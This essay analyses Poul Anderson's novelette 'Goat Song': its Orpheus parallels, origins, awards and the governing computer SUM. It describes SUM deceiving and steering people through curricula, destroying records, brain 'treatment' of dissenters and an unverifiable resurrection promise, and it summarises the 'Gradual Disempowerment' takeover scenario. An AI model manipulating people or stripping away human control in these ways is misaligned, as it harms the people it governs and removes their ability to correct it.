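# Poul Anderson's "Goat Song" and SUM, the computer that promises resurrection

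## The story and where it came from

"Goat Song" is a science fiction novelette by the American writer Poul Anderson. *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* published it in February 1972, and it won the Hugo and the Nebula, the two best-known awards in the field. It retells the Greek myth of Orpheus, the singer who went to the underworld to bring back his wife, and moves it to a future Earth ruled by a computer called SUM. SUM keeps a record of everyone who dies and promises to bring them all back to life one day.

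Anderson (1926–2001) came from a Danish-American family, earned a physics degree from the University of Minnesota in 1948 and made his living by writing from then on. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Anderson, Poul*, he won seven Hugos and three Nebulas, all for shorter fiction, and drew on both Scandinavian literature and science throughout his career. "Goat Song" also combines myth and science, though its main myth is Greek.

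### The plot

Anderson's "Goat Song" (February 1972) is narrated by a singer known only as Harper. His lover has died of a snakebite. He had many pet names for her, but the reader never learns her real name. The story opens in autumn, with Harper waiting on a hillside for the Dark Queen, SUM's human representative, who spends half of each year among people and half linked to the machine. Thrakia, who desires him and leads a band of women in the wildcountry (land where no act is punishable), begs him to give up. He goes down to the road, blocks the Queen's vehicle and sings to her about death. Shaken, she takes him to SUM's fortress.

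SUM studies him while he sleeps, then talks to him in his own voice. Harper offers to be SUM's prophet if it returns the dead woman. SUM accepts. It has already grown her a new young body and imprinted her stored record on it. But as a test, Harper must first walk out of the fortress without looking behind him. He walks through miles of tunnel without looking back, but turns at the last door. She is there, just waking, and reaches for him. A robot strikes her down and carries her away.

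SUM lets Harper go because an enemy will supply it with useful data. He spends the winter as a mad beggar, and by spring young people have begun to follow him. He decides SUM must be destroyed. On the steps of a library, with the whole planet watching, he debates the Dark Queen. He then cuts off his soul bracelet, the device everyone wears on the wrist to record them for storage in SUM, and smashes it with an ax. A riot follows, then a war. Some women he has offended form a savage sect in the wildcountry. In the last scene, three days before the spring equinox, he climbs barefoot through snow to meet them. He expects to die there, so that his followers can believe he has risen from the dead. The story ends before anyone touches him, with the women standing black against a red sky.

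### The Orpheus myth

The fullest ancient versions of the myth are in Virgil's *Georgics* and Ovid's *Metamorphoses*. As *Orpheus in Black* (Schliephake, 2016) outlines it, Orpheus is a prince of Thrace whose singing and lyre-playing can alter the course of nature. His wife Eurydice dies of a snakebite soon after the wedding. He goes down into Hades, the land of the dead, and his music persuades its keepers to release her on condition that he does not look back until both have left. He doubts that she is behind him, turns, and loses her for good. Afterwards he wanders in grief and avoids women, until the maenads, the frenzied female worshippers of the god Dionysus, tear him to pieces.

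Nearly every part of this has a counterpart in Anderson's future. SUM's fortress is the underworld. It lies below ground in a lifeless region, across a river that Harper guesses may be liquid hydrogen for cooling the machinery. The Dark Queen is Persephone, the goddess who spends part of each year with the king of the dead and the rest in the upper world. The "Winged Heels", which collect the souls of the newly dead for SUM, recall the winged sandals of Hermes, the god who led souls down to Hades. Thrakia's name is close to the Greek for Thrace, and her women are the maenads. Anderson prepares for the ending from the first pages, where Thrakia wears paint and a necklace of bird skulls, and Harper mentions uneasy rumours about what her followers do after they take their drugs. The ending does not name her among the women, but the hill is apparently the same one, with the same ancient apple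 trees, and the geese that flew out over it in autumn are returning.

The snakebite in "Goat Song" follows Virgil's version of the myth rather than Ovid's. In Virgil, Eurydice is running from Aristaeus, a beekeeper, when the snake bites her; in Ovid, she is walking through the grass with nymphs. Harper's lover was alone in desert wildcountry while Harper hunted for stones to make her a necklace. A man approached her, and when she refused him, he threatened force. She fled barefoot and stepped among vipers. Harper found her hours later, too late for a doctor to save her.

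Orpheus wins Eurydice back by moving the rulers of the dead with a song, but in Anderson's version Harper's songs move only the Dark Queen. She warns him that her recommendations are only a few of the billions of items SUM will consider. SUM agrees to the bargain because it calculates that he might be useful. In *Goat Song, by Poul Anderson*, a review in From the Heart of Europe, Nicholas Whyte observes that Death, in the shape of SUM, plays a much more active part here than in the classical myth.

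Anderson also changes what the hero knows. Harper half remembers that this year of his life has happened before, and he spends three days in the library looking for the tale. A computer search finally finds it, and he reads "who I am". Anderson never prints the name Orpheus. SUM, which had not connected the myth with Harper either, replies on the screen that the match is a coincidence or a necessary result of the logic of events. When Harper suggests destiny, SUM answers "meaningless" three times. From then on Harper plays the part knowingly. Unlike Orpheus, the maenads' victim, he has read how the story ends when he walks up the hill.

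He also means his own death to serve a purpose. Whyte finds both this self-sacrifice and the promise of bodily resurrection reminiscent of Christianity, and the resemblance is probably deliberate. Schliephake notes that medieval readers already saw Orpheus as a redeemer akin to Christ.

### The title and the songs

The word "tragedy" comes from the Greek *tragōidia*, which combines *tragos* (goat) and *ōidē* (song). The story's title is a literal translation of the Greek and hints at the tragic ending.

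Hardly any of the words Harper sings are his own. He explains that people in his time still make music, but people in earlier ages "had words to sing with", so he sets old poems he has rediscovered to new melodies. Anderson does not identify the poems in the text, but Whyte lists Swinburne, Brooke, Dunbar, Arnold, Wolfe, Wordsworth, Shakespeare, the Psalter and the anonymous ballad "Tom o' Bedlam".

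Each poem Harper performs suits its moment. He stops the Dark Queen's vehicle with one by William Dunbar, a Scottish poet who wrote around 1500. Its Latin refrain, *Timor mortis conturbat me*, means "the fear of death troubles me", and its verses list the people whom death takes, including princes and prelates, the knight in the field and the baby at the breast. Harper has to break off for a moment when he reaches the beautiful lady in her bower. The Queen, who has died and returned many times, finally claps her hands to her ears. He pleads for the dead woman with elegies by Matthew Arnold and Charles Wolfe. He recites part of a psalm to SUM as a sample of what a prophet could do for it. He sings "Tom o' Bedlam", the song of a mad beggar, when he is a mad beggar himself.

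Later, when he has his wits back and an audience of young people, he performs the dirge from Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, in which golden lads and girls "come to dust" like everyone else. His listeners protest that this is false, since they will sleep for a while and then live forever in SUM. This is the first time in the story that anyone has cast doubt on the official promise in front of a crowd.

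Whyte gives two reasons for this borrowing. It shows how far the mechanised city culture has cut people off from their own past, and it spares the reader the verse that novelists tend to write for their fictional poets. Harper himself suggests a third when he says his songs affect people strongly because they hear in them dreads and passions that SUM's orderly world has given them no practice in feeling. Anderson makes a musician's magic believable in a scientific setting by basing it on the state of the listeners. Unlike Orpheus, who could enchant nature, Harper cannot charm a single machine, and SUM is interested in his singing only as a way to manage people.

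One chant near the end looks different from the rest. In it, a wolf breaks his chain, horsemen ride out, and SUM falls. Because it mentions SUM, it cannot be an old poem in its present form. The chained wolf comes from Norse myth, where he breaks loose at the end of the world, and the horsemen seem to come from the Book of Revelation.

### Milford, Ellison and Cocteau

Anderson traced the story to a small writers' conference in Pennsylvania in 1966, the Milford Science Fiction Writers' Conference. His account comes from *Going for Infinity* (2002), a retrospective collection for which he wrote the introductions, and DMR Books' *Poul Anderson* (2021) reprints it at length. One evening the writer Harlan Ellison carried his typewriter into the empty dining room and began a new story while the party went on next door. Now and then he came out, shouted a question and went back in with the answer.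 He asked Anderson something about Norse mythology and got, Anderson admitted, a "not-quite-correct answer". Whyte thinks he can see the result on the page, in a giant bird that Ellison calls Huergelmir. (Hvergelmir, in the Norse sources, is a spring.)

By the next day Ellison had finished "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which later won a Hugo. It is about a computer that has wiped out humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torment. Anderson said that the story haunted him, partly for its power and partly because of the evening, until everything "crystallized" as "Goat Song".

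He then wrote to ask Ellison whether he minded, and Ellison did not. Ellison told the same story much nearer the time, in a preface in his anthology *Dangerous Visions* (1967), which Whyte quotes. In that account, Anderson's note arrived only a month or so after the conference, when Anderson had just finished "Goat Song" and was about to send it to magazines. Ellison thought the courtesy unnecessary, writing that he was not "arrogant enough to believe that Poul Anderson needs to crib from me".

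The similarity between the two stories is less clear than either man's account suggests. Anderson named little more than one shared element, a giant computer that preserves human personalities as data after death. That describes "Goat Song" well but not Ellison's story, in which the computer keeps its five victims physically alive and they can escape only by dying. The stories are more alike in placing a person underground at the mercy of a computer that has power over life and death. Anderson may have merged the two plots in memory, since he was writing more than thirty years later.

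Anderson added that Jean Cocteau's film *Orpheus* (1950), which set the myth in modern France and made Orpheus a poet, had "no doubt" had some influence too. Whyte puts the debt much higher, holding that "Goat Song" relies on the film at least as much as on the legend. He says the beautiful woman who arrives in a remarkable vehicle and acts as a go-between with Death is lifted directly from Cocteau. The Dark Queen's vehicle and her manner at the roadside do look like Cocteau's. But her yearly coming and going is Persephone's, and the women on the hill are the maenads of the ancient poets, which suggests that Anderson had both the film and the old sources in mind.

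Anderson also believed that the idea of stored personalities was "pretty new at the time". Whyte disagrees and cites earlier examples. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's memory banks hold its citizens between lives. Jack Vance's *To Live Forever* also appeared in 1956, and Ballantine reissued it early in 1966, the year of the conference. Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry", from the spring of 1966, reverses the idea, with a computer that decides to become a man. So "pretty new" was generous even when Anderson was writing, and the idea was more familiar still by the time the story was published. Zelazny had used recording and reincarnation in *Lord of Light* (1967) and again in *Isle of the Dead* (1969), where Whyte finds the process almost identical to SUM's, except that it uses skull plates instead of bracelets. Robert Silverberg's *To Live Again* also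 appeared in 1969.

### Publication and awards

"Goat Song" was published more than five years after Anderson wrote it. He recalled that it sold quickly to "a well-paying magazine", which folded before it could publish the story. The manuscript then sat for years until Anderson, on the advice of the writer Barry Malzberg, got it back and placed it with *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*.

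He did not name the first buyer. Whyte presumes that it was *Worlds of Tomorrow*, a science fiction magazine edited by Frederik Pohl, and points out that Pohl's name appears nowhere in *Going for Infinity*. SF Magazines' *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction #249, February 1972*, a review of the whole issue, reports that the issue's introduction to the story said the buyer was a men's magazine, which is not named. The reviewer was surprised, and thought the story far too literary for that market. But the introduction is better evidence than Whyte's guess, because it was written when the facts were fresh, and writers did not usually call science fiction magazines "well-paying".

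"Goat Song" won the Nebula for 1972 and the Hugo in 1973, both for best novelette. The category covers stories between 7,500 and 17,500 words, longer than a short story and shorter than a novella, and the magazine's own index, Fantasy & Science Fiction's *Stories (by date)*, lists it as a novelette too. Rich Horton sets out the competition in Black Gate's *Golden Age of Science Fiction*:

| Award | Other nominees |
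|---|---|
| Hugo and Nebula | Harlan Ellison, "Basilisk"; William Rotsler, "Patron of the Arts" |
| Hugo | Gardner Dozois, "A Kingdom by the Sea"; James Tiptree, Jr., "Painwise" |
| Nebula | Alfred Bester, "The Animal Fair"; David Gerrold, "In the Deadlands"; Kate Wilhelm, "The Funeral" |

According to Whyte, the Dozois story was also on the Nebula ballot. "Painwise" had appeared in the same issue as "Goat Song". Two of the losing writers took part in the evening at Milford. Ellison wrote his story there, and its title came from a cartoon by Rotsler.

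"Goat Song" soon appeared in *Nebula Award Stories Eight* and *The 1973 Annual World's Best SF*, and Anderson included it in his own collection *Homeward and Beyond* (1975). Terry Carr left it out of his rival year's-best annual and did not give it an honourable mention, which puzzled the reviewer at SF Magazines. AuthorWars' *Goat Song* also lists a later paperback appearance in *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame, Volume IV*. When Anderson chose the story for *Going for Infinity*, he noted that nobody had reprinted it recently.

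## The promise to raise the dead

SUM has announced that it will begin to bring back the dead, young again and with all their memories, once society can absorb them. It can repeat this life after life for thousands of years, so people think of death as a sleep. Harper points out to Thrakia that SUM has given only "an announced policy", not its word. But the technology behind the policy is real, and SUM explains it when Harper comes to ask for the dead woman.

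### How re-creation works

The soul bracelet contains what SUM calls a "pseudovirus", a set of giant protein molecules that tap the wearer's bloodstream and nervous system. They record the chromosomes, the activity of the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and the permanent changes that experience leaves in the brain. When the wearer dies, the bracelet sends a radio signal strong enough to reach several collecting stations, and its shielding protects the record until the Winged Heels arrive. They carry the bracelet to the fortress, where SUM transfers its contents to a memory bank. From that record SUM can grow a young body in a vat and imprint the dead person's habits and memories on it.

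Doctors can also revive the recently dead by ordinary means if the body reaches them soon enough. The dead woman's body did not reach them in time, and after the authorities cremated her, only the record remained.

The Dark Queen dies and comes back every seven years, which keeps her young. Harper has never found out when she was first born, but she remembers the world before SUM stabilised it, so memories evidently survive many changes of body. But SUM admits that storage alters the record. It says the Queen "remembers each death", and it invites Harper to imagine a death longer than her short ones.

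Until then he had taken some comfort from Wordsworth's lines about a dead girl who neither hears nor sees. Now he wonders whether the stored memories circulate instead of lying still, as data did in some early computers, which kept pulses moving through tubes of mercury. If so, some remnant of her may be drifting through the machinery, aware only of having lost her life. SUM does not say whether he is right, and it has a motive for frightening him, since it is explaining why he should not ask. But if he is right, the policy is much less attractive than it sounds, even if SUM is sincere, because people who expect to sleep until they wake would spend centuries in that condition.

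### Harper's argument that SUM lies

Harper distrusts the promise long before he sees the fortress, but he gives his full argument only to the reader. When he hints at his doubts to Thrakia, she steps back and raises her hands as if to ward him off. He retreats to suggesting that an asteroid might destroy the system first, and she finds even that impossible.

Harper's argument against the promise starts from SUM's purpose, which is to keep society stable, just and sane. People instinctively need children, so SUM has to allow births, but it limits them to the number that keeps the population constant. People also need relief from the fear of death, which the promise gives them. But SUM has designed this society not to change, so Harper asks when conditions will be different enough for millions of the reborn to return safely. SUM manages people as it manages every other object in the world,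 and he sees no reason why it should not lie to them.

The point about births is stronger than Harper makes it sound. If the population is constant, the deaths in a year (D) must equal the births (B) plus the re-creations (R):

D = B + R

SUM already sets B equal to D, which leaves R at zero. It could make room by cutting births, but even with no births, R could only rise to D. As many people would then die each year as were revived, so the backlog would never shrink and people would have to take turns living. If the dead outnumbered the living by ten to one, each person would spend ten lifetimes in storage for every one they lived.

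Taking turns would fit the policy, which refers to life after life. Harper's premise that people must have children at the full replacement rate rules it out, but the story gives some reason to doubt the premise. The Dark Queen says that mothers seldom ask for a dead child back now that children go to the crèche so early. SUM has already weakened the bond between mother and child a good deal and might be able to weaken it further.

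SUM might also find room off Earth. Harper has been to space with someone called the Great Captain, and SUM sends out explorers. But nobody mentions a settlement on another world, and Anderson attributes the expeditions to SUM's "unappeasable hunger for data."

Harper's claim that a stable society will never change enough is weaker. SUM tells him that studying him may improve its techniques for governing human psychology and "its evolution". It also plans to destroy the old historical records once the culture is ready. So SUM does expect people to change, but the changes it mentions would make them easier to govern and wouldn't make room for anyone.

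The promise is useful to SUM whether or not it intends to keep it. SUM would make the same announcement in either case, so the announcement is not evidence of sincerity or deceit. Harper has shown that SUM has a motive to lie, but not that it is lying. No one can catch SUM breaking the promise, because SUM has set no date for keeping it.

SUM's actions out of public view are a better guide to its intentions than those the public can see. It had kept the dead woman's record in usable condition for months, when it could have thrown the record away without anyone finding out. That is slight evidence that SUM means to keep its promise, though it might want a complete record of every human mind for its own purposes.

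SUM is also more truthful with Harper than he expects. It truthfully tells him that it has re-created the woman and that one glance will end everything. It even warns him that it wants his hatred as an experimental tool, but adds that it has calculated that this warning will provoke him to his "utmost effort". SUM tells the truth here because the truth will work, and on another occasion a lie might work better. Harper's best-supported premise is that SUM treats people as objects. That premise gives people good reason not to rely on the promise, though it cannot show that the promise is false.

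### How many people SUM could bring back

The only practical detail SUM gives about its capacity is that re-creating the Dark Queen takes "weeks" and "every available biochemical facility". If each re-creation took three weeks, SUM could manage about 17 a year and would need nearly 58,000 years to re-create a million people.

A million is a modest figure, since Harper mentions that many aircars over a single city. The story does not give the world's population, so the second row below assumes one billion people who each live a hundred years, which means ten million die every year.

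| Task | Re-creations needed per year | Multiple of present capacity | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back one million people within a century | 10,000 | about 580 | about 9 |
| Keep pace with deaths in a population of one billion | 10 million | about 580,000 | about 19 |

These multiples are large but not absurd for a machine that runs the planet's factories and has been enlarging itself for generations. If SUM doubled its capacity every ten years, it would reach the first target in about 90 years and the second in about 190, so the calculation does not rule out mass resurrection.

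SUM has built very little so far, which looks worse for it. The Dark Queen has served it for centuries, and re-creating one woman still takes every facility it can find. A machine preparing to bring back millions would presumably have some spare capacity by now. SUM might answer that there is no point in building vats centuries before it needs them. It may also have exaggerated, since it was refusing a request. But the figure of "weeks" fits the events. Harper arrives in autumn, feels that he has slept for weeks or months, and comes out into snow. In that time SUM has grown the dead woman a new body.

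### The case against an exception

Thrakia and the Dark Queen both tell Harper that he cannot have what he wants. Thrakia says that if SUM made one special resurrection, it would have to do the same for everybody, and "the dead would overrun the living". Harper replies that the Dark Queen is already an exception. Thrakia answers that SUM needs a human liaison to govern rationally and must have chosen the Queen out of the whole world, whereas his girl was nobody.

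At 17 a year, though, the dead could not overrun a village. Harper would also be willing to offer SUM his own death in exchange, which would leave the population unchanged, but he never tells Thrakia this. A milder form of her objection still holds, and SUM makes it too: other people would resent it if it played favourites.

The Dark Queen objects that Harper's request is unfair, asking what right he has to the dead woman when no one else can have their dead back. Mothers have made such requests to her before, and she tells them that they may have another child. She asks at what age SUM could stop if it began re-creating infants.

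Harper answers that he and the woman are more necessary to each other than the sun or moon, and that the Queen could not find another couple like them. He then asks whether everyone is not entitled to what is necessary to his life. This last argument weakens his case for an exception, because it would give the same right to anyone who grieved as he does. He can claim an exception only if nobody else grieves like that. He more or less believes this, since he thinks the people around him care about preserving only their own minds, but the mothers who still ask are evidence that he is wrong.

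The shortage of capacity strengthens the Queen's objection. If SUM can re-create only a handful of people a year, it needs a fair way to choose them, and favoring the best singer on the planet is not obviously fair. But SUM is not re-creating anyone else's dead, so refusing Harper would not give another mourner his place. SUM does not settle the question of fairness, because it decides by how useful Harper will be.

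### The walk out of the fortress

SUM tests Harper by making him walk out behind a robot without looking back. At some point the woman will join him, conditioned by SUM to walk too quietly for him to hear. If he glances back even once, SUM will treat it as rebellion, "and that ends everything". SUM explains that he is sceptical of its goodness, and that it needs proof of his trust before it gives him the importance that her return would bring. It also wants the walk to begin the "reconditioning" that a prophet will need.

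These terms leave him with almost no evidence. He cannot see or hear her, he does not know when she is supposed to arrive, and the robot does not answer questions. Early on he tries to get around the rule. He lifts his harp past his shoulder, as if to play, and checks whether the polished wood reflects a light behind him, but it does not.

His first doubts are about SUM's intentions. It may be walking him to exhaustion so that he will give no trouble when he finds nobody there. He rejects this idea because SUM could have just turned him down. But it may be planning a series of shocks to break him, ending with her absence, or it may have recalculated and changed its mind.

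Then he begins to doubt SUM's competence. The vat could have produced a monster, or a body "with no awareness behind the eyes". This gives him his best reason for looking. If something is subtly wrong with her, he ought to find out now, while she is barely awake and SUM can still correct it. If he waits until they are outside, he may have to take her back to the gate and ask SUM to destroy her and start again.

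Late in the walk he thinks about what she might want. Nobody has asked her whether she wants to be a prophet's wife. If she is there at all, she is following him naked through bitter cold, and he may not turn round to offer her his clothes.

Harper understands that by not looking back he is declaring SUM "all-powerful, all-wise, all-good". But the test is a poor measure of whether he believes this, because a complete sceptic with enough willpower could pass it, and Harper very nearly does. Several of the thoughts that tempt him to turn come from concern for the woman rather than doubts about SUM's honesty, so a more selfish man might have found the walk easier.

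At the last door Harper thinks he hears her cry out, and he turns. He never learns whether the cry was a final test, a trick of his exhausted mind or the work of destiny. If SUM arranged the cry, it added a provocation it had not mentioned when it set the terms. But SUM had kept its promise. The woman is there, and her face shows that she knows and loves him. Seeing her disproves his worst fears, though he cannot tell from a glance whether something less visible was wrong with her.

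SUM asks everyone else for the same trust. They must believe its promise that the dead will eventually return, though they will live their whole lives without seeing it happen, whereas Harper could have checked SUM's promise to him at the door at the end of the tunnel.

His later claims do not match what he saw. He assures his young followers that they will not live forever in SUM, and says he knows this because he has been there. On the library steps he goes further and tells the crowd that SUM "will not, cannot raise us". He may be right that it will not, but he has seen it raise one woman, and he does not mention that she stood up, knew him and reached for him.

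The Dark Queen, who has returned from death many times, stands in front of him as he speaks. She could point to herself as a second counterexample, but she does not. She tells the crowd that SUM refused to pander to his special wishes at everyone else's expense, which is also misleading, since SUM had agreed to his request.

Harper's claim that SUM "cannot" raise the dead is easier to defend if he means that it cannot raise everybody, which is true at its present capacity. He may also mean that whatever SUM grows in its vats is not the person who died.

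### Would she be the same woman?

That depends first on whether the bracelet could capture enough of her. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists whether memories could be read from the structure of a perfectly preserved brain. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. For a working digital copy of the whole brain that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour, the median was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of that individual's brain cells during life, which is closer to what the bracelet does. These are opinions from fewer than one in ten of the people invited. The survey also assumed a map of the entire brain, whereas the bracelet somehow collects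 everything from the wrist. According to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, researchers can image volumes of only about one cubic millimetre in enough detail to show synapses, and a human brain is more than a million times that size.

Even a perfect record would leave the philosophical question of whether the person raised is the one who died. Philosophers often discuss an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy somewhere else. Many think the traveller dies and a replica walks out. Others think the traveller survives, because the person who arrives has the same memories and character, and these are all that connect anyone to the person they were yesterday.

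Re-creation is a harder case than the imaginary machine. Months in storage altered the dead woman's record, and her new body is not a copy of the old one as it was when she died. As far as anyone knows, SUM could also imprint the same record on two bodies. Both women would remember Harper, but they could not both be the one woman who died in the desert. People who think memory and character are enough to make someone the same person usually reply that she survives as long as there is only one of her, or that being strictly the same person matters less than having someone continue her life.

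The Dark Queen cannot settle the question, because a replica with her memories would also speak of the years before SUM's choice as her own past. Harper leaves it open. He expects that his resurrected lover "will always be a little haunted", and he is ready to love her anyway.

The robot that takes her away seems to send a charge through her brain. Black Gate's Rich Horton describes this as a return to SUM's memory banks, and her old record may still be there. But Anderson does not mention a bracelet on her new body, so SUM may have no record of her waking and recognising Harper. SUM has killed either Harper's lover or, if she was only a copy, a new person it had only just made and woken.

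In public Harper insists that there is no life in SUM, but when he speaks to the dead woman near the end of the story, he seems to believe that some part of her is still inside it. By then he wants SUM to let her go rather than bring her back, and he tells her that SUM will fall one day and that she "may go back to earth and rain".

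## How SUM governs

SUM can promise to raise the dead, and put off doing it, because it runs everything the living depend on. When Harper arrives to ask for the dead woman back, SUM explains how this came about. People built it to help govern a "civilization grown too complex". It had a programme of self-expansion, and as it grew it took over one kind of decision after another. "People were happy to be relieved of responsibility," it says, describing no struggle, and they could see that it ran things better than they did.

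SUM says that it "took over" these decisions, but in the next sentence it says that people gave them to it. Both could be true. A city might ask a computer to forecast its demand for electricity, later let it set the prices, and eventually stop checking them. The city would then have given up control of its power supply without ever voting to.

Only SUM describes the handover, and SUM controls the records. But Harper, who has good reason to dispute its account, comes to agree with it. When he preaches against SUM, he tells people that they have made themselves slaves to a thing "which their own ancestors began". Nicholas Whyte, in From the Heart of Europe, also reads the story as a "libertarian parable" about a tyranny that people imposed on themselves. He suggests that the Harlan Ellison story closest to it may be "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman", in which a prankster defies a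 society run by the clock, rather than Ellison's story about a murderous computer.

### Comfort and control

Harper admired SUM's work until the woman he lived with died. Their home was on the hundred and first floor of a desirable building, and they "gloried in belonging" to their city, which he describes as a single immortal organism. SUM directed traffic, ran nuclear power plants and automated factories, distributed goods, and handled sanitation and repairs. At home, machines cooked and cleaned, and the front door recognised their friends. Harper still has enough money to live out his life without working, if he eats sparingly and keeps no home. Rich Horton, in Black Gate, calls this future "quasi-Utopian" and notes that computers rigorously controlling a civilisation were a fairly common idea in science fiction at the time.

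Much of SUM's control comes from deciding what people learn. It writes every school curriculum, and the teaching machines connect directly to it. Harper's education consisted of "science, rationality, good sane adjustment". Children learn to laugh at sarcasm about anything beyond the measurable universe, a habit the Dark Queen later exploits in debate. Recordings and "neuronic teaching" have fixed grammar and pronunciation. People have nearly lost the word "crazy" and say "untranquil" or "disequilibrated" instead. Harper notices, though, that meanings still drift.

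SUM has dropped the old historical records from the curriculum and plans to destroy them. It says they are "unquantitative" and therefore misleading, and it cites Harper as an example of the damage they do. SUM may be sincere, since a machine that reasons from measurements could regard the *Iliad* as bad data.

Other controls work on people's feelings. On the night Harper grieves in his apartment, the medicine cabinet pushes drugs at him, and Thrakia comes round and kindly tries to tease him out of a mood that seems unnatural to her. Clinics adjust the brains of people who stay unhappy. SUM tells Harper that if he goes on making trouble, people will come to find him a nuisance, and eventually somebody will decide that he needs psychiatric treatment. They will consult SUM's diagnostic service, which will recommend "certain excisions". Ordinary, well-meaning people would bring him in without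 any order from SUM.

SUM also licenses births and gives each child a number. Harper bitterly calls his number his real name. The promise of resurrection relieves people's fear of death.

Officially, the wildcountry "helps consolidate society" by giving the most violent people somewhere to vent their passions. Thrakia's followers spend a few weeks there each year, partly so that they will appreciate civilisation when they go home. The theory assumes that people have a certain amount of violence in them and are calmer once they have used it up. Harper, who has watched the visitors for months, thinks practice is making them worse. Their ceremonies and cruelties grow more elaborate every year, and they go home thinking of the trip as fresh air and exercise.

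If he is right, SUM is training people in the behaviour it wants to eliminate. The policy also harms SUM in a way it may not have considered. A man threatened the woman in the wildcountry, where nobody could punish him, and her death turned a contented citizen into SUM's worst enemy.

SUM backs its rule with force. Missiles, energy weapons and robot aircraft surround its fortress, and the Dark Queen's vehicle carries arms and armour. SUM can also call on military robots and on monitors, who act as police. Anderson mentions no foreign power that these weapons might deter. They could be left over from an earlier age, but they suggest that SUM doesn't fully trust its popularity.

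### Whether people consent

SUM tells Harper that its authority still depends on "a substantial consensus". The claim is convenient, since SUM is using it to refuse him a favour, but SUM's behaviour fits it. When Harper asks to die, SUM answers that killing him would be "inexpedient" because too many people know that he went away with the Dark Queen, so it evidently takes public opinion into account.

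Most people seem content. Anyone may petition the Dark Queen during her yearly tour, and nobody in the story is known to have asked her for a different government. The first large crowd that hears Harper preach is mostly against him. Harper had no serious quarrel with SUM until he lost a woman it would not give back. He had already read widely in the old books and taken some of his pet names for her from them, so knowing about the past does not by itself turn people against SUM.

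SUM shapes the minds that consent to it. The people who first handed over their decisions had run their own affairs and could compare SUM's results with theirs, but their descendants have no such experience. As far as the story shows, only the Dark Queen remembers the world before SUM, and she says that everyone in it was insane. Everybody else judges SUM by standards they learned from SUM. If they become noticeably dissatisfied, they are candidates for brain treatment, which turns opponents into supporters. A ruler with that procedure would have a substantial consensus however badly it governed, so the size of the consensus is almost worthless as evidence that SUM governs well.

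Every society forms its children's opinions, and a defender of SUM could point out that this doesn't make all consent worthless. But human governments have rivals, and their citizens can usually find books their government dislikes. They can also stay angry without a surgeon correcting them. People's consent to SUM would mean more if they kept giving it after reading the old records, and SUM intends to make that impossible.

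Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a comparable handover to real AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments in small steps, without any plot by the machines, as AI does more of the work. A state run by AI might seem "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime and better public services, much like Harper's city. They see competition as a main driver, because a company or country that keeps people in charge loses to one that does not. People may therefore give up decisions they would prefer to keep, whereas Anderson's people are glad to be rid of theirs. They also expect many systems to drift away from human interests together, with no single ruler, and they think the drift could leave people unable to afford food or land. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios,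 observes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress, which Anderson's story seems to need too. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not cite Anderson, and the likeness is no sign of influence. It also argues that governments have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. SUM has automated factories and robot troops, so by this argument it has little reason to keep serving anybody.

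### Awe and the prophet

SUM still seems to need people's belief, which Harper tells it "depends more on awe than on reason". In his view, SUM has absorbed the gods rather than abolished them.

Much in the story supports him. People call the record in the bracelet a soul, and Harper refers to SUM as "our lord". People are afraid to meet the Dark Queen except in a crowd, in a town, under bright lights. When Thrakia makes a gesture to ward off Harper's doubts, he recognises the beginnings of an exorcism, although nobody has ever taught her such a ritual. SUM's schools have removed the old superstitions, and people have directed the same feelings at SUM.

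Harper proposes to make this worship official. He first raises the idea in the Dark Queen's vehicle, promising to praise SUM "till men dance for joy to hear Its name" if he gets the dead woman back. The Queen doubts such things matter to SUM. He shrugs and says songs could be useful.

In the fortress he offers to be SUM's prophet and asks for her as his reward. He argues that if SUM works a miracle for him, everyone else's faith will grow stronger. SUM objects that his theory of religion rests on no exact data and that SUM has no miracles to work. He then threatens to kill SUM, presumably by turning people against it. SUM replies with its forecast of the clinic, and he goes back to his offer, saying, "I can make You into God." SUM answers that in a sense it already is God, but it eventually accepts him because the odds favour his being useful. After setting the look-back test, it calls him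 "worshipper" as it says goodbye.

Harper knows what he is giving up to get the dead woman back. When SUM mentions its plan to destroy the historical records, he says people can then believe SUM existed before the world did, but he doesn't care as long as he gets his girl back. He has already told the Dark Queen that he resents humanity's loss of self-determination only because "such abstractions" are all he has left. With the dead woman beside him, he would stop worrying about the distant future.

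This is much the same bargain earlier generations made when they let SUM relieve them of responsibility, except that Harper understands it better than they probably did. It is also a reason to take SUM's account of its rise seriously. If someone as clear-sighted as Harper would hand over everyone's future for the one thing he wants, millions of people could have done it for an easier life. Harper later publicly accuses SUM of reviving myth to control people, without mentioning that he had volunteered to help.

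### What SUM is for

Harper recalls that SUM's original programme was "optimization of total human activity", but he is not sure that it still is. SUM has been adding to itself for so long that he doubts whether even the Dark Queen understands its purpose. She does not contradict him, and only tells him not to speak as if SUM were alive.

The phrase would be a poor guide even if SUM had never changed, because optimising a total requires deciding what to measure, and "activity" could mean factory output, the number of peaceful days or almost anything else. A total can also rise while some of the people who contribute to it suffer badly. Elsewhere Harper infers that the aim is a stable, just and sane society, but SUM never states its aim in any of its conversations with him. Anderson also leaves the name SUM unexplained, and it could be either the English word for a total or the Latin for "I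 am".

SUM's conduct suggests that it has come to want data for their own sake. It sends explorers into space to collect them, and later risks its society's stability for them. SUM might say that better data will lead to better government, but nobody could tell from outside whether its aim was to govern people well or to study them.

### Whether anyone is there

The Dark Queen calls SUM a "computer-effector complex", meaning a machine that calculates and acts through other machines. She says it thinks more widely and deeply than any human but is not aware of anything, and that this is partly why it decided it needed her. When Harper asks whether she is certain, she hesitates before saying yes.

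Thrakia repeats the general belief that the Queen gives SUM "emotional and cultural feedback" to go with its statistics. The Queen herself doesn't explain what she supplies.

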